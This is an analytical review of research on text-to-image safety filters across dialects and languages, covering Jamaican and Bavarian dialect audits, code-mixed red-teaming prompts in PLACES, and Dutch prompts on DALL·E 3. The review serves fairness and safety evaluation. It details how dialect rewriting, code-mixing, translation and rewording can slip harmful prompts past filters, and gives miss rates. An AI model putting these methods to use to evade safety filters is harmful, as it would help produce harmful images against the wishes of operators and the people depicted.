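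The typo control has two weaknesses. First, a typo can destroy the word that makes a prompt harmful, while a dialect version usually keeps it, so typos may lower detection for reasons other than unfamiliarity. Second, the distances come from CLIP, but NSFW-T has its own encoder, so two prompts that are equally unusual by CLIP's measure may not be equally unusual for NSFW-T.

I find the comparison between dialects more convincing than the evidence from typos. The harmless prompts in Jamaican and African American English are about equally far from standard English (CLIP similarities of 0.67 and 0.69), yet NSFW-T's false positive rate halved in one dialect and doubled in the other.

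Distance from standard English can't explain that, so NSFW-T must be reacting to particular words or phrases, which may be signs of informality more than of dialect. The score for a prompt about a passenger train at a station rose from 0.15 to 0.93 in its Chicano English version, where the visible changes are mostly casual wording, such as "and stuff", that many standard English speakers also use. A filter trained to find unprofessional Reddit posts could easily have learned to give such wording higher scores. The audit didn't test casual standard English versions of the prompts, which would have separated the two explanations.

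### From the filter to the picture

The researchers also used Stable Diffusion 1.4 without safeguards to generate pictures from both prompts in each pair, starting from the same noise. Two image classifiers gave the dialect pictures almost the same harm scores as the standard ones. No average changed by more than 1.89 points, on scales where the harmful standard prompts averaged 9.57 and 51.26. A third classifier rated the pictures from Jamaican English prompts slightly less harmful, probably because the model followed those prompts less well. The harmful dialect prompts were therefore still about as dangerous as the originals, and the image generator did not cause the filters' unequal decisions.

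This applies only to harm. *DialectGen* (2025) reports that a single dialect word lowered the performance of current image and video models by 32% to 48%. Dialect speakers helped write and check its prompts, which test whether a model knows a particular dialect word. GPT-5.4's versions seem to keep most of the standard nouns, which makes them easier for a model to draw.

Two further safeguards work during generation. PromptGuard adds a learned safety instruction to the encoded prompt, while Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) steers the picture away from harmful concepts as the model removes noise. The researchers counted a harmless picture as over-censored if the safeguard reduced its CLIP similarity to the standard prompt by more than 0.1. This is a rough measure, because a change in style or layout can also lower the similarity.

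With PromptGuard, the over-censorship rate was about 20% for standard English and 40% to 50% for the dialects. With SLD, it was below 1% for all six varieties. Kim and colleagues conclude that the problem arises where the system processes text. The results fit that conclusion, but SLD's rates may also be uniformly low because it intervenes less. Among pairs where the broader of the two classifiers rated both unguarded pictures harmful, SLD left 54% to 66% of the pictures harmful, depending on the variety, while PromptGuard left 5% to 15%.

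PromptGuard's over-censorship also doubled in Indian English, a dialect that hardly affected NSFW-T. General unfamiliarity could explain the doubling, and the researchers report the typo control only for the three prompt filters.

### German and Arabic

Kim and colleagues repeated the test of OpenAI's service in two other languages, each in a standard and a regional variety.

| Variety | Harmful prompts caught |
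| --- | --- |
| Standard English | 30.01% |
| Jamaican English | 25.41% |
| Standard German | 31.86% |
| Bavarian | 24.14% |
| Modern Standard Arabic | 27.71% |
| Egyptian Arabic | 25.23% |

Detection fell by 7.72 points from Standard German to Bavarian and by 2.48 points from Standard Arabic to Egyptian Arabic. The false positive rate stayed below 0.5% throughout.

The filter caught a slightly higher share of prompts in standard German than in standard English, and a higher share than in any of the five English dialects, so a prompt in another language is not necessarily less likely to be caught by this filter. The comparison looks fair because the German and Arabic prompts are translations of the same English ones. The researchers don't state how many prompts they used, but all four rates correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 2,216, which would be an unlikely coincidence if the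 sets were a different size.

The German result also agrees with OpenAI's own tests. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) lists German, but not Arabic, among the languages in which the new model performs better than the previous model did in English.

The Bavarian figure is less certain. GPT-5.4 translated the English prompts into German and then rewrote the German in Bavarian, so errors could accumulate over two steps. It was also told to improvise phonetic spellings, and without a typo control it is unclear how much of the 7.72 points came from the spelling alone.

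Results for Arabic dialects vary by system. *SalamahBench* (2026) reports that ALLaM, an Arabic language model, was slightly less likely to give unsafe answers in four of five regional varieties than in standard Arabic. *Mizan* (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026) found over-blocking in a leading language model with strengthened safeguards. The model refused to explain some everyday Iraqi words, which it classified as policy violations, but answered every question in standard Arabic. Both papers tested language models that answer in text, where refusals come from the model as well as from any filter around it.

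### How much dialect a filter needs in training

To test whether unbalanced training data could cause the problem, Kim and colleagues trained their own filters. They started from DistilBERT, a small language model, and used 90% of the prompts for training and the rest for testing. They kept all six versions of each prompt together in either the training set or the test set. They fixed the amount of training data and varied only the share of standard English in it.

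The test prompts fall into 12 groups, one of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts for each variety of English. Worst-group accuracy is the filter's lowest accuracy on any group. The figures are averages over ten training runs.

| Standard English in training | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Average gap in false positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 95.04% | 68.17% | 11.47 points |
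| 99.5% | 97.72% | 84.58% | 5.24 points |
| 99.0% | 99.95% | 99.54% | 0.12 points |
| 97.5% | 99.91% | 99.12% | 0.19 points |
| 16.7% (all six equal) | 100.00% | 99.95% | 0.00 points |

The filter trained only on standard English was 95% accurate overall but misclassified almost a third of the prompts in the group where it performed worst. Replacing 1% of the roughly 4,150 training prompts with dialect ones (about 42 prompts, or eight per dialect) nearly eliminated the problem.

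At 99.5%, the standard deviation across runs was almost 20 points. The researchers also tried training the filter on equal numbers of examples from each group, without collecting new ones. This raised worst-group accuracy at 99.5% from 84.58% to 90.79%. They recommend the technique, but with ten runs and that much variation, the improvement could easily be due to chance.

Surprisingly, eight prompts per dialect were enough. DistilBERT may have needed only a small correction because it had already learned from a large amount of general text. The task was also probably too easy. GPT-5.4 had written the harmless prompts as lists of keywords, full of camera terms like "35mm lens" and "8k", while the harmful examples in the paper read like ordinary sentences. A filter could separate the two mostly by their form.

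That shortcut would produce the failures seen in the experiment. When GPT-5.4 rewrote a keyword list in chatty dialect, it sometimes dropped the camera terms, which made the harmless prompt resemble the harmful ones. A filter trained only on standard English would then flag it. Adding a few harmless dialect prompts to the training data would be enough to correct the mistake. The researchers checked that no test prompt had a near-copy in the training data, but this doesn't detect a difference in format between harmless and harmful prompts. Harmless prompts written as full sentences would have made a better test.

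The experiment also explains only one kind of error. All the filters caught harmful prompts almost equally well in every variety of English, so the imbalance did not reproduce the failure of OpenAI's service to catch some of them. OpenAI says it trained the service on a mixture of real usage, expert labels and synthetic examples, but it gives no breakdown by language or dialect.

### Dialects written by a machine

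No native speaker reviewed the audit's prompts. The translation method came from *EnDive* (Gupta, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), which gave GPT-4o three examples of each dialect and had native speakers rate 120 of the translations. The average ratings for faithfulness, fluency and formality were at least 6.02 out of 7. But those translations were of school-style problems and reading questions, not image prompts, and the audit used a different model to translate.

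Kim and colleagues used an automatic check instead. Another model translated the dialect prompts back into standard English, and a third rated how harmful the original and the back-translation were, on a five-level scale adapted from *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2024). The two ratings were identical for 94.86% of pairs. This is good evidence that the meaning was preserved, but no evidence that the dialect was natural, because a capable translator can recover the meaning of a sentence that nobody would say.

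Models seem to exaggerate dialect. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black Americans rated how strongly texts showed features of African American English. GPT's continuations of transcribed speech averaged 1.18, while the real continuations averaged 0.18. However, *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models use too few of the dialect's grammatical features. Both findings could be true if models rely on a few conspicuous markers, such as dropped letters, and use too little of the dialect's grammar.

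For NSFW-T, this could mean that the audit overstates how often real speakers would have a harmless prompt blocked. It probably also makes the solution in the training experiment look too easy. The same model wrote the training and test prompts, so a filter could learn the markers that model used most from eight examples and be tested on the same markers, even though real speakers vary much more.

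Results are more mixed on a dataset written by native speakers. For *ArabicDialectSafety*, Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026) collected 24,051 prompts in standard Arabic and five dialects and trained a filter on 70% of them. The filter's F1 score, here on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.96 for both standard and Egyptian Arabic, although Egyptian made up only 9% of the data. It was 0.95 for Algerian, which made up 4%, but only 0.85 for Moroccan, which made up 10%.

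Zaghouani and colleagues suggest that Moroccan Arabic did worse because its vocabulary is more distinctive and it had less training data. The amount of training data can't explain the result on its own, since Algerian had less than half as much. The prompts also differ in difficulty. All the safe Egyptian and Algerian prompts are in the adult content category, whereas the safe Moroccan ones concern self-harm, violence and harassment, and the filter had to tell them apart from unsafe prompts on the same subjects. A 1% share of dialect may be enough when harmful and harmless prompts look very different, but 10% was not enough in this harder case.

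## Mixed-language prompts from Ghana, Nigeria and India

Students at four universities in Ghana, Nigeria and India wrote the prompts in *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026), whereas a language model wrote the dialect prompts in the filter audit. The students looked for harmful pictures and could write in any language they liked. Many of their prompts combine English with a local language, which linguists call code-mixing. The dataset, PLACES, contains 26,139 pairs, each with a prompt and a picture that a student flagged as harmful.

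### How the students worked

The team avoided capital cities and, in India, the largest cities as well. The last row of the table gives figures for Adversarial Nibbler, an earlier online challenge with almost the same interface.

| Source | Flagged pairs | Different prompts | People who submitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cape Coast, Ghana | 6,565 | 4,977 | 81 |
| Kano, Nigeria | 5,152 | 4,805 | 183 |
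| Mangalore, Karnataka, India | 7,536 | 5,547 | at least 140 |
| Phagwara, Punjab, India | 6,886 | 5,286 | 120 |
| Adversarial Nibbler | 3,025 | 2,396 | 104 |

Each university could recruit up to 200 students and 15 faculty supervisors, who had 12 weeks to produce 5,000 prompts. Funding was about $120 to $150 per person. The Indian universities set weekly quotas and paid each student a fixed amount, while the African ones paid per prompt and added extras such as certificates or internet data.

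The students first attended online workshops on image models and the harms they can cause, then campus events where they brainstormed prompts around local metaphors and symbols. In Nigeria, for instance, some participants objected to a picture of a cat's eye because they associate cats with witchcraft.

For each prompt, the interface showed 12 pictures in random order, at most two from each of seven models. The models were versions of Stable Diffusion and of Google's Imagen and MUSE, and the students couldn't see which model had made each picture. A student who found a harmful picture selected it and answered four questions: what strategy the prompt used, what kind of harm the picture contained, which group it targeted, and what prompt would describe the picture accurately. Supervisors checked the answers.

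In weekly meetings with the supervisors, the researchers encouraged longer prompts, everyday language and subjects from the students' own lives, and discouraged repetition. PLACES therefore shows what students can find when urged to write about local life, which may differ from what they would normally type. All the teaching was in English, which may have led the students to use more English than usual. The dataset contains only flagged pictures, so it can't be used to calculate an attack success rate.

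The students spent weeks looking for disturbing pictures, which is unpleasant work. The team warned them beforehand, let them leave at any time without penalty, and gave them practical advice and a list of support services. In Punjab, the budget also covered a counsellor, and about 39% of the students used the service. Because that share is high, other projects of this kind should probably budget for a counsellor too.

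### Counting the languages

Anyone could enter Adversarial Nibbler. Judging by web traffic, about 57% of its participants were in North America, 20% in Asia and 13% in Europe. A language detector found 21 languages in its prompts, compared with 25 to 55 at each PLACES site. But it detected a switch of language within a sentence in 42.2% of Nibbler prompts, compared with 20% in PLACES.

The detector probably made mistakes, since it would be strange for a mostly Western group to mix languages twice as often as students in Kano and Mangalore. Zhang, Riesa and colleagues (2018) introduced the detector in *A Fast, Compact, Accurate Model for Language Identification of Codemixed Text* and tested it on sentences that contained 1.15 languages on average. It found an average of 1.27. It assigns at most two languages to a sentence, so it must have labelled about 27% of the sentences as mixed, when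 at most 15% were.

Names are one likely source of error. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) lists the words most closely associated with each kind of harm, and the list for sexual images includes many artists' names, several of them not English. A detector could easily mistake such a name for a switch of language. One participant also supplied about 37% of the pairs in the challenge's first round, so a single person's habits could have a large effect on the total.

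The PLACES counts also have problems. The researchers discarded implausible languages such as Greek and Russian, but Japanese and Indonesian still appear among the ten most frequent non-English languages they chose to analyse. Each site also supplied at least twice as many prompts as the online challenge, which gave the detector more chances to report a rare language, correctly or not. Local languages can be difficult even for specialised tools. *CoLI-Machine Learning Approaches for Code-mixed Language Identification at the Word Level* (Shashirekha, Balouchzahi and colleagues, 2022) reports an average F1 score of 0.64 out of 1 for its best system at sorting the words of mixed Kannada and English text.

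The students used local languages, including Hausa, Yoruba, Hindi and Kannada. PLACES also has more prompts written entirely in a language other than English. But the 20% and 42.2% figures are too unreliable to show which group mixed languages more.

### Each prompt and its translation

Rastogi and colleagues tested whether mixing languages helps a harmful prompt get past a filter. They used Google Translate to translate the non-English parts of each mixed prompt into English, then ran both versions through two classifiers, ShieldGemma and Perspective. ShieldGemma is a downloadable filter from Google. Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores how toxic a text is and is usually used to moderate online comments.

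| Result | ShieldGemma | Perspective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged in both versions | 3.33% | 15.66% |
| Flagged only in English | 2.13% | 5.27% |
| Flagged only in mixed form | 1.57% | 4.97% |
| Flagged in neither | 92.97% | 74.10% |

ShieldGemma flagged 3.33% of the prompts in both English and mixed form, and another 2.13% only in English. It therefore missed the mixed form of about 39% (2.13 / 5.46) of the prompts it flagged in English. For Perspective, the figure is about 25% (5.27 / 20.93). Rastogi and colleagues conclude that mixed prompts can get around filters that would have caught their English versions.

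Both percentages are correct, but they cover only prompts that were flagged in English. Those prompts can only keep or lose their flag in the mixed version, so any inconsistency looks like evasion. Starting from the mixed prompts instead would make English look like a way to evade the filters too. ShieldGemma flagged 4.90% of the mixed prompts, and about 32% of those flagged prompts lost their flag in English. For Perspective, the figure is 24%.

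The total share of flagged prompts is a better measure of whether mixing helps. It barely changes:

| Filter | Flagged in English | Flagged in mixed form | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ShieldGemma | 5.46% | 4.90% | 0.56 points |
| Perspective | 20.93% | 20.63% | 0.30 points |

The paper doesn't report the number of mixed prompts in this test or a significance test. If the test used all the mixed prompts in PLACES, which make up 20% of the 20,553 prompts, it covered about 4,100. ShieldGemma would then have flagged about 87 prompts only in English and 64 only in mixed form. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time. For Perspective, the split would be about 216 to 204, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance more than half the time.

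ShieldGemma may have a small weakness with mixed-language prompts, while Perspective shows no sign of one. The 6% figure somewhat overstates the evidence for a weakness, because it was calculated as if every prompt were independent, and students often wrote several similar ones.

### A gap or an unstable filter?

The ShieldGemma filter's decisions can be very unstable even within English. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) had a language model reword chatbot answers in English while keeping their meaning. At least one rewording changed the decision for 38.9% of the answers that the larger version of ShieldGemma had confidently rated unsafe, and for 53.1% with the smaller version. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 39% in PLACES, because they concern answers instead of prompts, and any of several rewordings could change the decision on an answer.

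The PLACES test needed a control for this. The researchers could have reworded each translated prompt in English and counted how many decisions changed, much as the dialect audit used typos. If rewording had changed as many decisions as translation did, there would be little reason to blame the mixture of languages.

Machine translation may itself have caused some of the changes. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that translation can introduce or hide toxic content, and lists code-mixed text among the inputs most at risk. Here, the software also had to identify which words to translate. If a detector mistakes a surname for a foreign word, the "English version" may differ from the original only in that name.

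The paper's two examples are more straightforward because only one noun changes in each. In one, the filter flagged a request for a man holding a rope when the prompt used the Hausa word "igiya", but not when it used "rope". This false alarm would be a nuisance to a Hausa speaker who wanted that picture.

Nobody labelled the prompts in this test as harmful or harmless, so we can't tell how many of the other changes were also corrections. The workshops steered students towards prompts that look innocent, and ShieldGemma flagged only about one in twenty. Some of those flags could be mistakes, in either language.

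Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *BanglaShield*, avoided this problem by starting from 2,049 Bangla prompts with known labels, 1,351 of them unsafe. Software replaced roughly 40% of the words in each prompt with English, Hindi or Urdu ones. Three existing filters let through these shares of the unsafe prompts:

| Filter | Bangla | Mixed | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 2.8 points |
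| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 35.2% | 2.5 points |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 2.0 points |

The filters were already poor at Bangla, and mixing made them only slightly worse. The researchers also had six language models rate each prompt's harm on a four-level scale. For every model, mixing changed more ratings from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and the difference was significant for four of the six. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, went from right to wrong on 5.2% of the prompts and from wrong to right on 3.1%.

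This suggests both explanations are partly true. Most of the changes cancel out, as they would with an unstable classifier, but a small net loss remains. However, the test compares mixed prompts with Bangla prompts, not English ones. The mixed prompts are also artificial, because the software swapped individual words without following the grammar bilingual speakers use.

Mixing languages could matter more in other parts of a system. *A Two-Way Street* (2026), a survey of research on code-mixing, reports that mixed prompts also weaken the safety behaviour of language models. Rastogi and colleagues tested only text classifiers and did not generate pictures from the translated prompts, so PLACES does not measure whether a mixed prompt produces more or fewer harmful pictures than its English version.

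A developer could translate each prompt before filtering it. In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), this approach beat ready-made toxicity classifiers in 12 of 16 languages. In the PLACES test, it would have added only about half a percentage point to the share of prompts ShieldGemma flagged. Blocking a prompt if either the original or the translation triggers the filter would raise that share from 4.90% to 7.03% for ShieldGemma and from 20.63% to 25.90% for Perspective. Without labels, it is impossible to tell how many of the extra flags would be false alarms.

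According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will shut down after December 31, 2026, so researchers can repeat that half of the test only until then.

### Harms that the form didn't list

The submission form offered four kinds of harm: sexual images, violence, stereotypes, and hate or harassment. Students could also choose "other" and explain. Written comments accompany 15.3% of the pairs, but only 0.3% of those from Nigeria, so the researchers left Nigeria out of this analysis.

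A language model grouped the comments from each remaining site into 60 themes with up to ten examples each. Two researchers then read the examples, so they saw at most 1,800 of about 4,000 commented pairs. The analysis shows what kinds of complaint exist but not how common they are. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that the model may also have missed some themes.

These are some of the pictures that students objected to:

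| Picture | Why a student objected | Did the prompt ask for it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An Indian child greets an elder with a handshake | A respectful child would touch the elder's feet | No |
| An African man waves with his left hand | People in the student's community in Ghana frown on this | No |
| The goddess Saraswati holds a guitar | She should hold a veena, a traditional Indian instrument | No |
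| A white surgeon operates on a sheep | The prompt asked for a surgeon from the Ewe, an ethnic group in Ghana | No |
| People wear sandals inside a temple | This violates the temple's purity | Yes |
| Someone keeps peacocks as pets | Indian law protects them | Yes |
| Ga fishermen go out on a Tuesday | This is a taboo in Ghana | Yes |
| A monitor lizard is inside an Indian house | It is a bad omen | Yes |

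Other complaints were about stereotypes that weren't in the prompt. Requests for ordinary streets, homes and workplaces produced images of dirt and poverty, sometimes even when the prompt implied wealth. A request for a religious Indian produced only images of Hindus.

Quaye and colleagues had already found pictures that broke religious food rules, and their form used one such case as an example. PLACES adds many more kinds of norms, such as rules about footwear, offerings, days of the week and which hand to use.

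The researchers also ran ShieldGemma 2, an image checker that looks for violence, sexual content and dangerous content, on the pictures in PLACES. It rated 55.5% of them safe. It passed 85.5% of the pictures that students had labelled sexually explicit, but only 50.0% of those they had labelled as stereotypes, even though it doesn't check for stereotypes.

The checker probably did miss some of those sexual images. Others may count as sexual only by a stricter local standard, since one student objected to the "sexual intimacy" in a picture of two people sharing an umbrella. The 85.5% therefore can't be used as the checker's error rate for sexual content.

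### Quality, norms and safety

A guitar in Saraswati's hands and a burger in place of vada pav, an Indian snack, look like ordinary drawing mistakes. If every such mistake counted as a safety failure, the term would cover most of what image models get wrong. The models in PLACES were also fairly old, so newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes. The sheep is plainly a comprehension failure, because the model read "Ewe" as the English word for a female sheep.

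But a mistake can be both a quality failure and an insult. A worshipper may be insulted by a wrongly drawn veena even if the model simply lacked pictures of one. An Ewe surgeon is missing from a picture that was supposed to show one. Google Research's *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* argues for testing innocent-looking prompts partly because they reveal harms to well-intentioned users, and this is a good example. The wrong snack seems different. It is annoying, and never drawing local food correctly implies that part of the world is unimportant, but one such picture is hard to call unsafe.

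Users may also want pictures that conflict with local beliefs. A filmmaker might need a scene of fishermen breaking the Tuesday taboo, and a novelist might want a picture of a monitor lizard in the house. Blocking those requests would impose a local belief on every user, including people from the same town who don't share it. Students also objected to a picture of Christians singing carols outside a mosque, which other people might see as a sign of friendship.

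PLACES doesn't show how widely the objections are shared. A student raised each objection and a supervisor checked it, but the paper reports no independent ratings from others in the same community. The students were also younger and better educated than their neighbours.

Outside raters aren't an obvious improvement. In the first round of the online challenge, five professional raters examined each submission. Participants had reported sexual content in 821 pictures, and at least three raters agreed on 769 of them. Participants had reported stereotypes in 407 pictures, but at least three raters agreed on only 3. Quaye and colleagues suspect that people's backgrounds strongly affect what they see as a stereotype. Several independent raters from each community would give better evidence than either arrangement, especially if the researchers published how often the raters disagreed.

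Developers could not fix the handshake or the guitar with a prompt filter. An image checker that recognised the guitar could block the picture, but then the user would get no Saraswati at all. Fixing these failures requires better training pictures and captions. Better support for local languages would not be enough, because most of the prompts printed in the paper are in English.

A filter could block requests for pictures that break a taboo, but someone would first have to decide whose taboos it should enforce and for which users. Rastogi and colleagues do not answer that question.

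## Testing commercial image APIs in other languages

In many of the experiments so far, researchers could download the image model, switch off its filters or retrain one component at a time. Outsiders testing an API model can only send a prompt and receive pictures or an error message, and from those they have to work out why Dutch or Hindi prompts gave a different result from English ones.

### What a tester can't see

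Testers of commercial image APIs can't see the training data. The Images 2.5 system card lists OpenAI's sources as the public internet, partner companies, users, and the company's own trainers and researchers, but doesn't break them down by language. Testers therefore can't check whether results follow the amount of training text in each language, as Kakebayashi and Mori tried to do for Stable Diffusion. A 2026 study of GPT-based systems found that results varied with language in a way that translation quality alone did not explain, and the researchers had to guess at the training distribution.

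Prompt rewriting has become harder to observe. DALL·E 3 returned its rewritten prompt in a field alongside the picture, but OpenAI now describes that field of its Image API as "For dall-e-3 only". With a newer model, a tester can't use this field to check whether the system translated a Hindi prompt, toned it down or left it alone.

The choice of API also affects what a test measures. According to OpenAI's image generation guide, developers can call the image model directly or have a language model such as GPT-6.2 Astra call it as a tool. The same Hindi sentence may go through different steps on the two routes. Developers can also choose between standard and less restrictive filtering.

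When OpenAI blocks a request, the error may include the stage at which it was blocked: "input" for the prompt or uploaded pictures, "output" for the generated picture, or "unknown". It may also include a broad category, such as violence, but no classifier scores. OpenAI's system card describes two checks on the prompt, and the "input" label doesn't show which of them blocked the request.

In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that a request for several pictures can return fewer than requested, with no reason given. The unsafe score then depends on which number the tester divides by. If a tester requests ten pictures and receives four, one of them unsafe, the score is 0.25 when divided by pictures received but 0.10 when divided by pictures requested. If the image checker blocks more pictures for prompts in one language than in another, dividing by pictures received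 will distort the comparison.

A tester can measure how much the rate of unsafe pictures users receive differs between languages, but usually can't tell which part of the system caused the difference.

### English and Dutch prompts on Stable Diffusion

In his master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Unsafe Synthetic Image Generation*, Pladet (2024) compared Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose workings are public, with DALL·E 3, whose workings are hidden. He ran Stable Diffusion himself and used DALL·E 3 through OpenAI's API. Both models are now old, so the results are mainly useful as an example of how to interpret such a test.

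Pladet had chatbots write 500 violent and 500 sexually explicit prompts in English, then had ChatGPT translate them into Dutch. When a model blocked a prompt, he tried a reworded version in a second round. He graded the returned images by hand from 0 (no violence or nudity) to 5 (extreme or graphic).

Stable Diffusion blocked 57.6% of the sexually explicit prompts in English and 11.4% in Dutch. Pladet concludes that its moderation works better in English, but the filter he describes can't be worse at handling Dutch, because it checks the finished picture without processing the prompt. It converts the picture into numbers and compares them with the numbers for 17 sensitive concepts. Pladet calls the filter text-based in some places, but this mechanism checks images.

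His counts from the first round suggest a better explanation:

| Result of 500 sexually explicit prompts | English | Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checker blocked the picture | 288 | 57 |
| Delivered, with some nudity | 50 | 11 |
| Delivered, no nudity | 162 | 432 |

If every blocked picture contained nudity, the model drew nudity for 338 of the English prompts (68%) and 68 of the Dutch ones (14%). The checker caught about the same share of those pictures in both languages (85% in English and 84% in Dutch). It blocked fewer pictures in Dutch because the model rarely drew what the Dutch prompts asked for.

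The assumption won't be exactly right, because image checkers also block some harmless pictures. The Dutch figure of 84% also has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, because it comes from only 68 pictures. But the violent prompts show the same pattern, and Stable Diffusion delivered a picture for every one of them. Pladet saw at least implied violence in 36.6% of the English pictures and 10.0% of the Dutch ones.

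He also used a CLIP encoder to measure how well the pictures matched their prompts. For violent prompts, where the checker removed nothing, the median score was 0.263 in English and 0.240 in Dutch, a difference far too large to be due to chance. For sexually explicit prompts, the medians were almost equal, at 0.243 in English and 0.240 in Dutch. This seems to contradict the comprehension explanation, but the checker had already removed 288 English pictures, probably including many of the closest matches.

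Pladet identifies one weak spot in the filters, in the second round on Stable Diffusion. The checker blocked 75% of the reworded English prompts but only 37% of the Dutch ones. Nudity appeared in 4 of the 36 delivered Dutch pictures (11%) and 5 of the 72 English ones (7%). Pladet calls this difference in nudity very slim, and chance could easily explain it.

Testers of OpenAI's current models could attempt the same calculation with the "input" and "output" labels, if the errors include them. They would first have to exclude the prompts blocked at the input stage. The calculation would still not show whether a harmless picture came from a misread prompt or from cautious rewriting.

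### DALL·E 3 and translation before filtering

DALL·E 3 blocked nearly the same share of the original sexually explicit prompts in both languages, but the other results are less tidy.

| Prompts sent to DALL·E 3 | Blocked, English | Blocked, Dutch | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexually explicit, original | 474 of 500 (95%) | 470 of 500 (94%) | 0.68 |
| Sexually explicit, reworded | 427 of 474 (90%) | 377 of 470 (80%) | 0.00003 |
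| Violent, original | 227 of 500 (45%) | 332 of 500 (66%) | below 0.0001 |
| Violent, reworded | 180 of 227 (79%) | 255 of 332 (77%) | 0.55 |

Pladet's percentages vary slightly across the thesis. The counts in this table reproduce the results of his significance tests, so they are probably correct. The only large discrepancy is in the last row, where he reports 72% for English but the counts give 79% (180 of 227).

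Translation could explain the near-tie in the first row. DALL·E 3 translated Dutch prompts into English and then rewrote them, and it also rewrote English prompts. If the filter checks the rewritten prompt, it checks English text in both cases.

The rewritten prompts give some support to this. Pladet scored them with Perspective, the toxicity service used in the PLACES test. For sexually explicit prompts, rewriting lowered the median score from 0.57 to 0.06 for those written in English and from 0.37 to 0.07 for those written in Dutch. So by this measure, the image model received similar text whichever language the user wrote in.

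The size of the drop is harder to trust. The API returned the rewritten prompt with each delivered picture, and DALL·E 3 delivered pictures for only 26 of the 500 English prompts in the first round. If the "after" scores cover only accepted prompts and the "before" scores cover all prompts, much of the drop could come from the filter blocking the most explicit ones.

Equal blocking rates also don't prove that prompts were translated before filtering, because a filter that worked well in Dutch would produce the same result. Such a filter is quite plausible, since Kim and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation service caught slightly more harmful prompts in standard German than in standard English. A check on the finished picture could have contributed too.

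The results for violent prompts don't fit the simplest version of the translation account, in which translation removes every difference between the languages. DALL·E 3 blocked 66% of the original Dutch prompts but only 45% of the English ones. Translation may have made the wording harsher. The rewritten violent prompts had a slightly higher median Perspective score when they started in Dutch (0.14) than in English (0.10). Alternatively, a separate filter may have processed the original Dutch and blocked it more strictly. Pladet couldn't determine the cause because the API didn't show him the order of the steps.

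The blocking rates also exaggerate the difference in results for users. Over both rounds, DALL·E 3 delivered pictures for 73 of the 500 sexually explicit prompts in English and 123 in Dutch. Pladet found some nudity in 5 of the English pictures and 7 of the Dutch ones, so nearly all the additional Dutch pictures were harmless.

The study included no harmless prompts, so it can't show whether the filter was better at recognising violence in Dutch or just blocked more Dutch prompts of all kinds. Even equal totals would not mean that the same prompts passed in both languages. In the first row, the 26 English prompts that passed may not all be translations of the 30 Dutch prompts that passed.

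### What translation can lose

Pladet suspects that translation lost important details. For the original violent prompts, the median match between picture and prompt was 0.257 in English but 0.184 in Dutch, a larger gap than on Stable Diffusion.

The low scores are weak evidence of lost meaning, because they came from Stable Diffusion's encoder, which was trained mainly on English. The encoder apparently compared each picture with the original Dutch sentence. Even if DALL·E 3 had translated the prompt perfectly and drawn an accurate picture, the score might have been low because the encoder processed the Dutch poorly. Scoring the same pictures against English versions of the prompts would have separated the two explanations.

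The thesis also tested only easy translations. ChatGPT had translated the prompts from English, so DALL·E 3 only had to translate fairly literal Dutch back into English. Prompts written by Dutch speakers would contain more slang, idioms and local references, which are harder to translate.

The effect of a translation error depends on which parts of the system receive the translation. Suppose a system translates a crude Dutch idiom into a harmless English sentence. If both the filter and the image model receive that sentence, the user gets a harmless but probably baffling picture. If only the filter receives it and the image model works from the original Dutch, the error may let a harmful request through. The filter could also wrongly flag a harmless idiom that sounds violent in English.

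The system has to leave words meant to appear in the picture untranslated. If someone asks for a shop sign in Hindi, the words on the sign have to stay in Hindi, so at least one safety check has to be able to read Hindi.

### DALL·E 2 in Spanish, Chinese and Hindi

An earlier evaluation, *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (2023), shows how uneven a commercial model's language ability could be. Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues tested 26 models on captions of ordinary photographs and on translations of those captions into Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. In the human evaluation, at least five people rated how well each picture matched the description on a scale from 1 to 5.

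DALL·E 2 had the best overall match of all the models.

| Prompt language | DALL·E 2's score | Change from English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 4.438 | |
| Spanish | 4.276 | −0.162 |
| Chinese | 3.902 | −0.536 |
| Hindi | 1.798 | −2.640 |

The lowest possible score is 1, so the model's Hindi score was about three quarters of the way down from its English score to the minimum. A safety test of DALL·E 2 in Hindi would mostly have measured its failure to understand the prompts, but a test in Spanish would have been reasonable.

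The best model for English was not the best for every language. Lee and colleagues report that GigaGAN and the DeepFloyd-IF models seemed to handle Hindi prompts, while CogView2 did better in Chinese than in English. They also complain that developers rarely documented which languages their models supported.

They included safety among their 12 areas of evaluation and counted how often DALL·E 2's API rejected prompts. They measured safety with I2P, the set of real-world prompts described earlier, but did not translate those prompts. They used the translated captions only to measure comprehension.

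### What OpenAI and Google publish about languages

Google has documented Imagen's language support more clearly than the developers in that evaluation documented theirs. Google Cloud's *Set text prompt language* lists English, simplified and traditional Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish. If Imagen detects a supported language, it translates the prompt into English. If it detects any other language, it uses the prompt as written and returns no error code, though this "might result in unexpected output".

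A tester who sends Imagen the same harmful request in Hindi and in Dutch is testing two different processes, because Imagen translates only the Hindi version. A low unsafe score in Dutch could mean that the model failed to understand the request, while a low score in Hindi would more likely reflect the safeguards or a mistranslation. The API would not indicate that it had handled the two requests differently.

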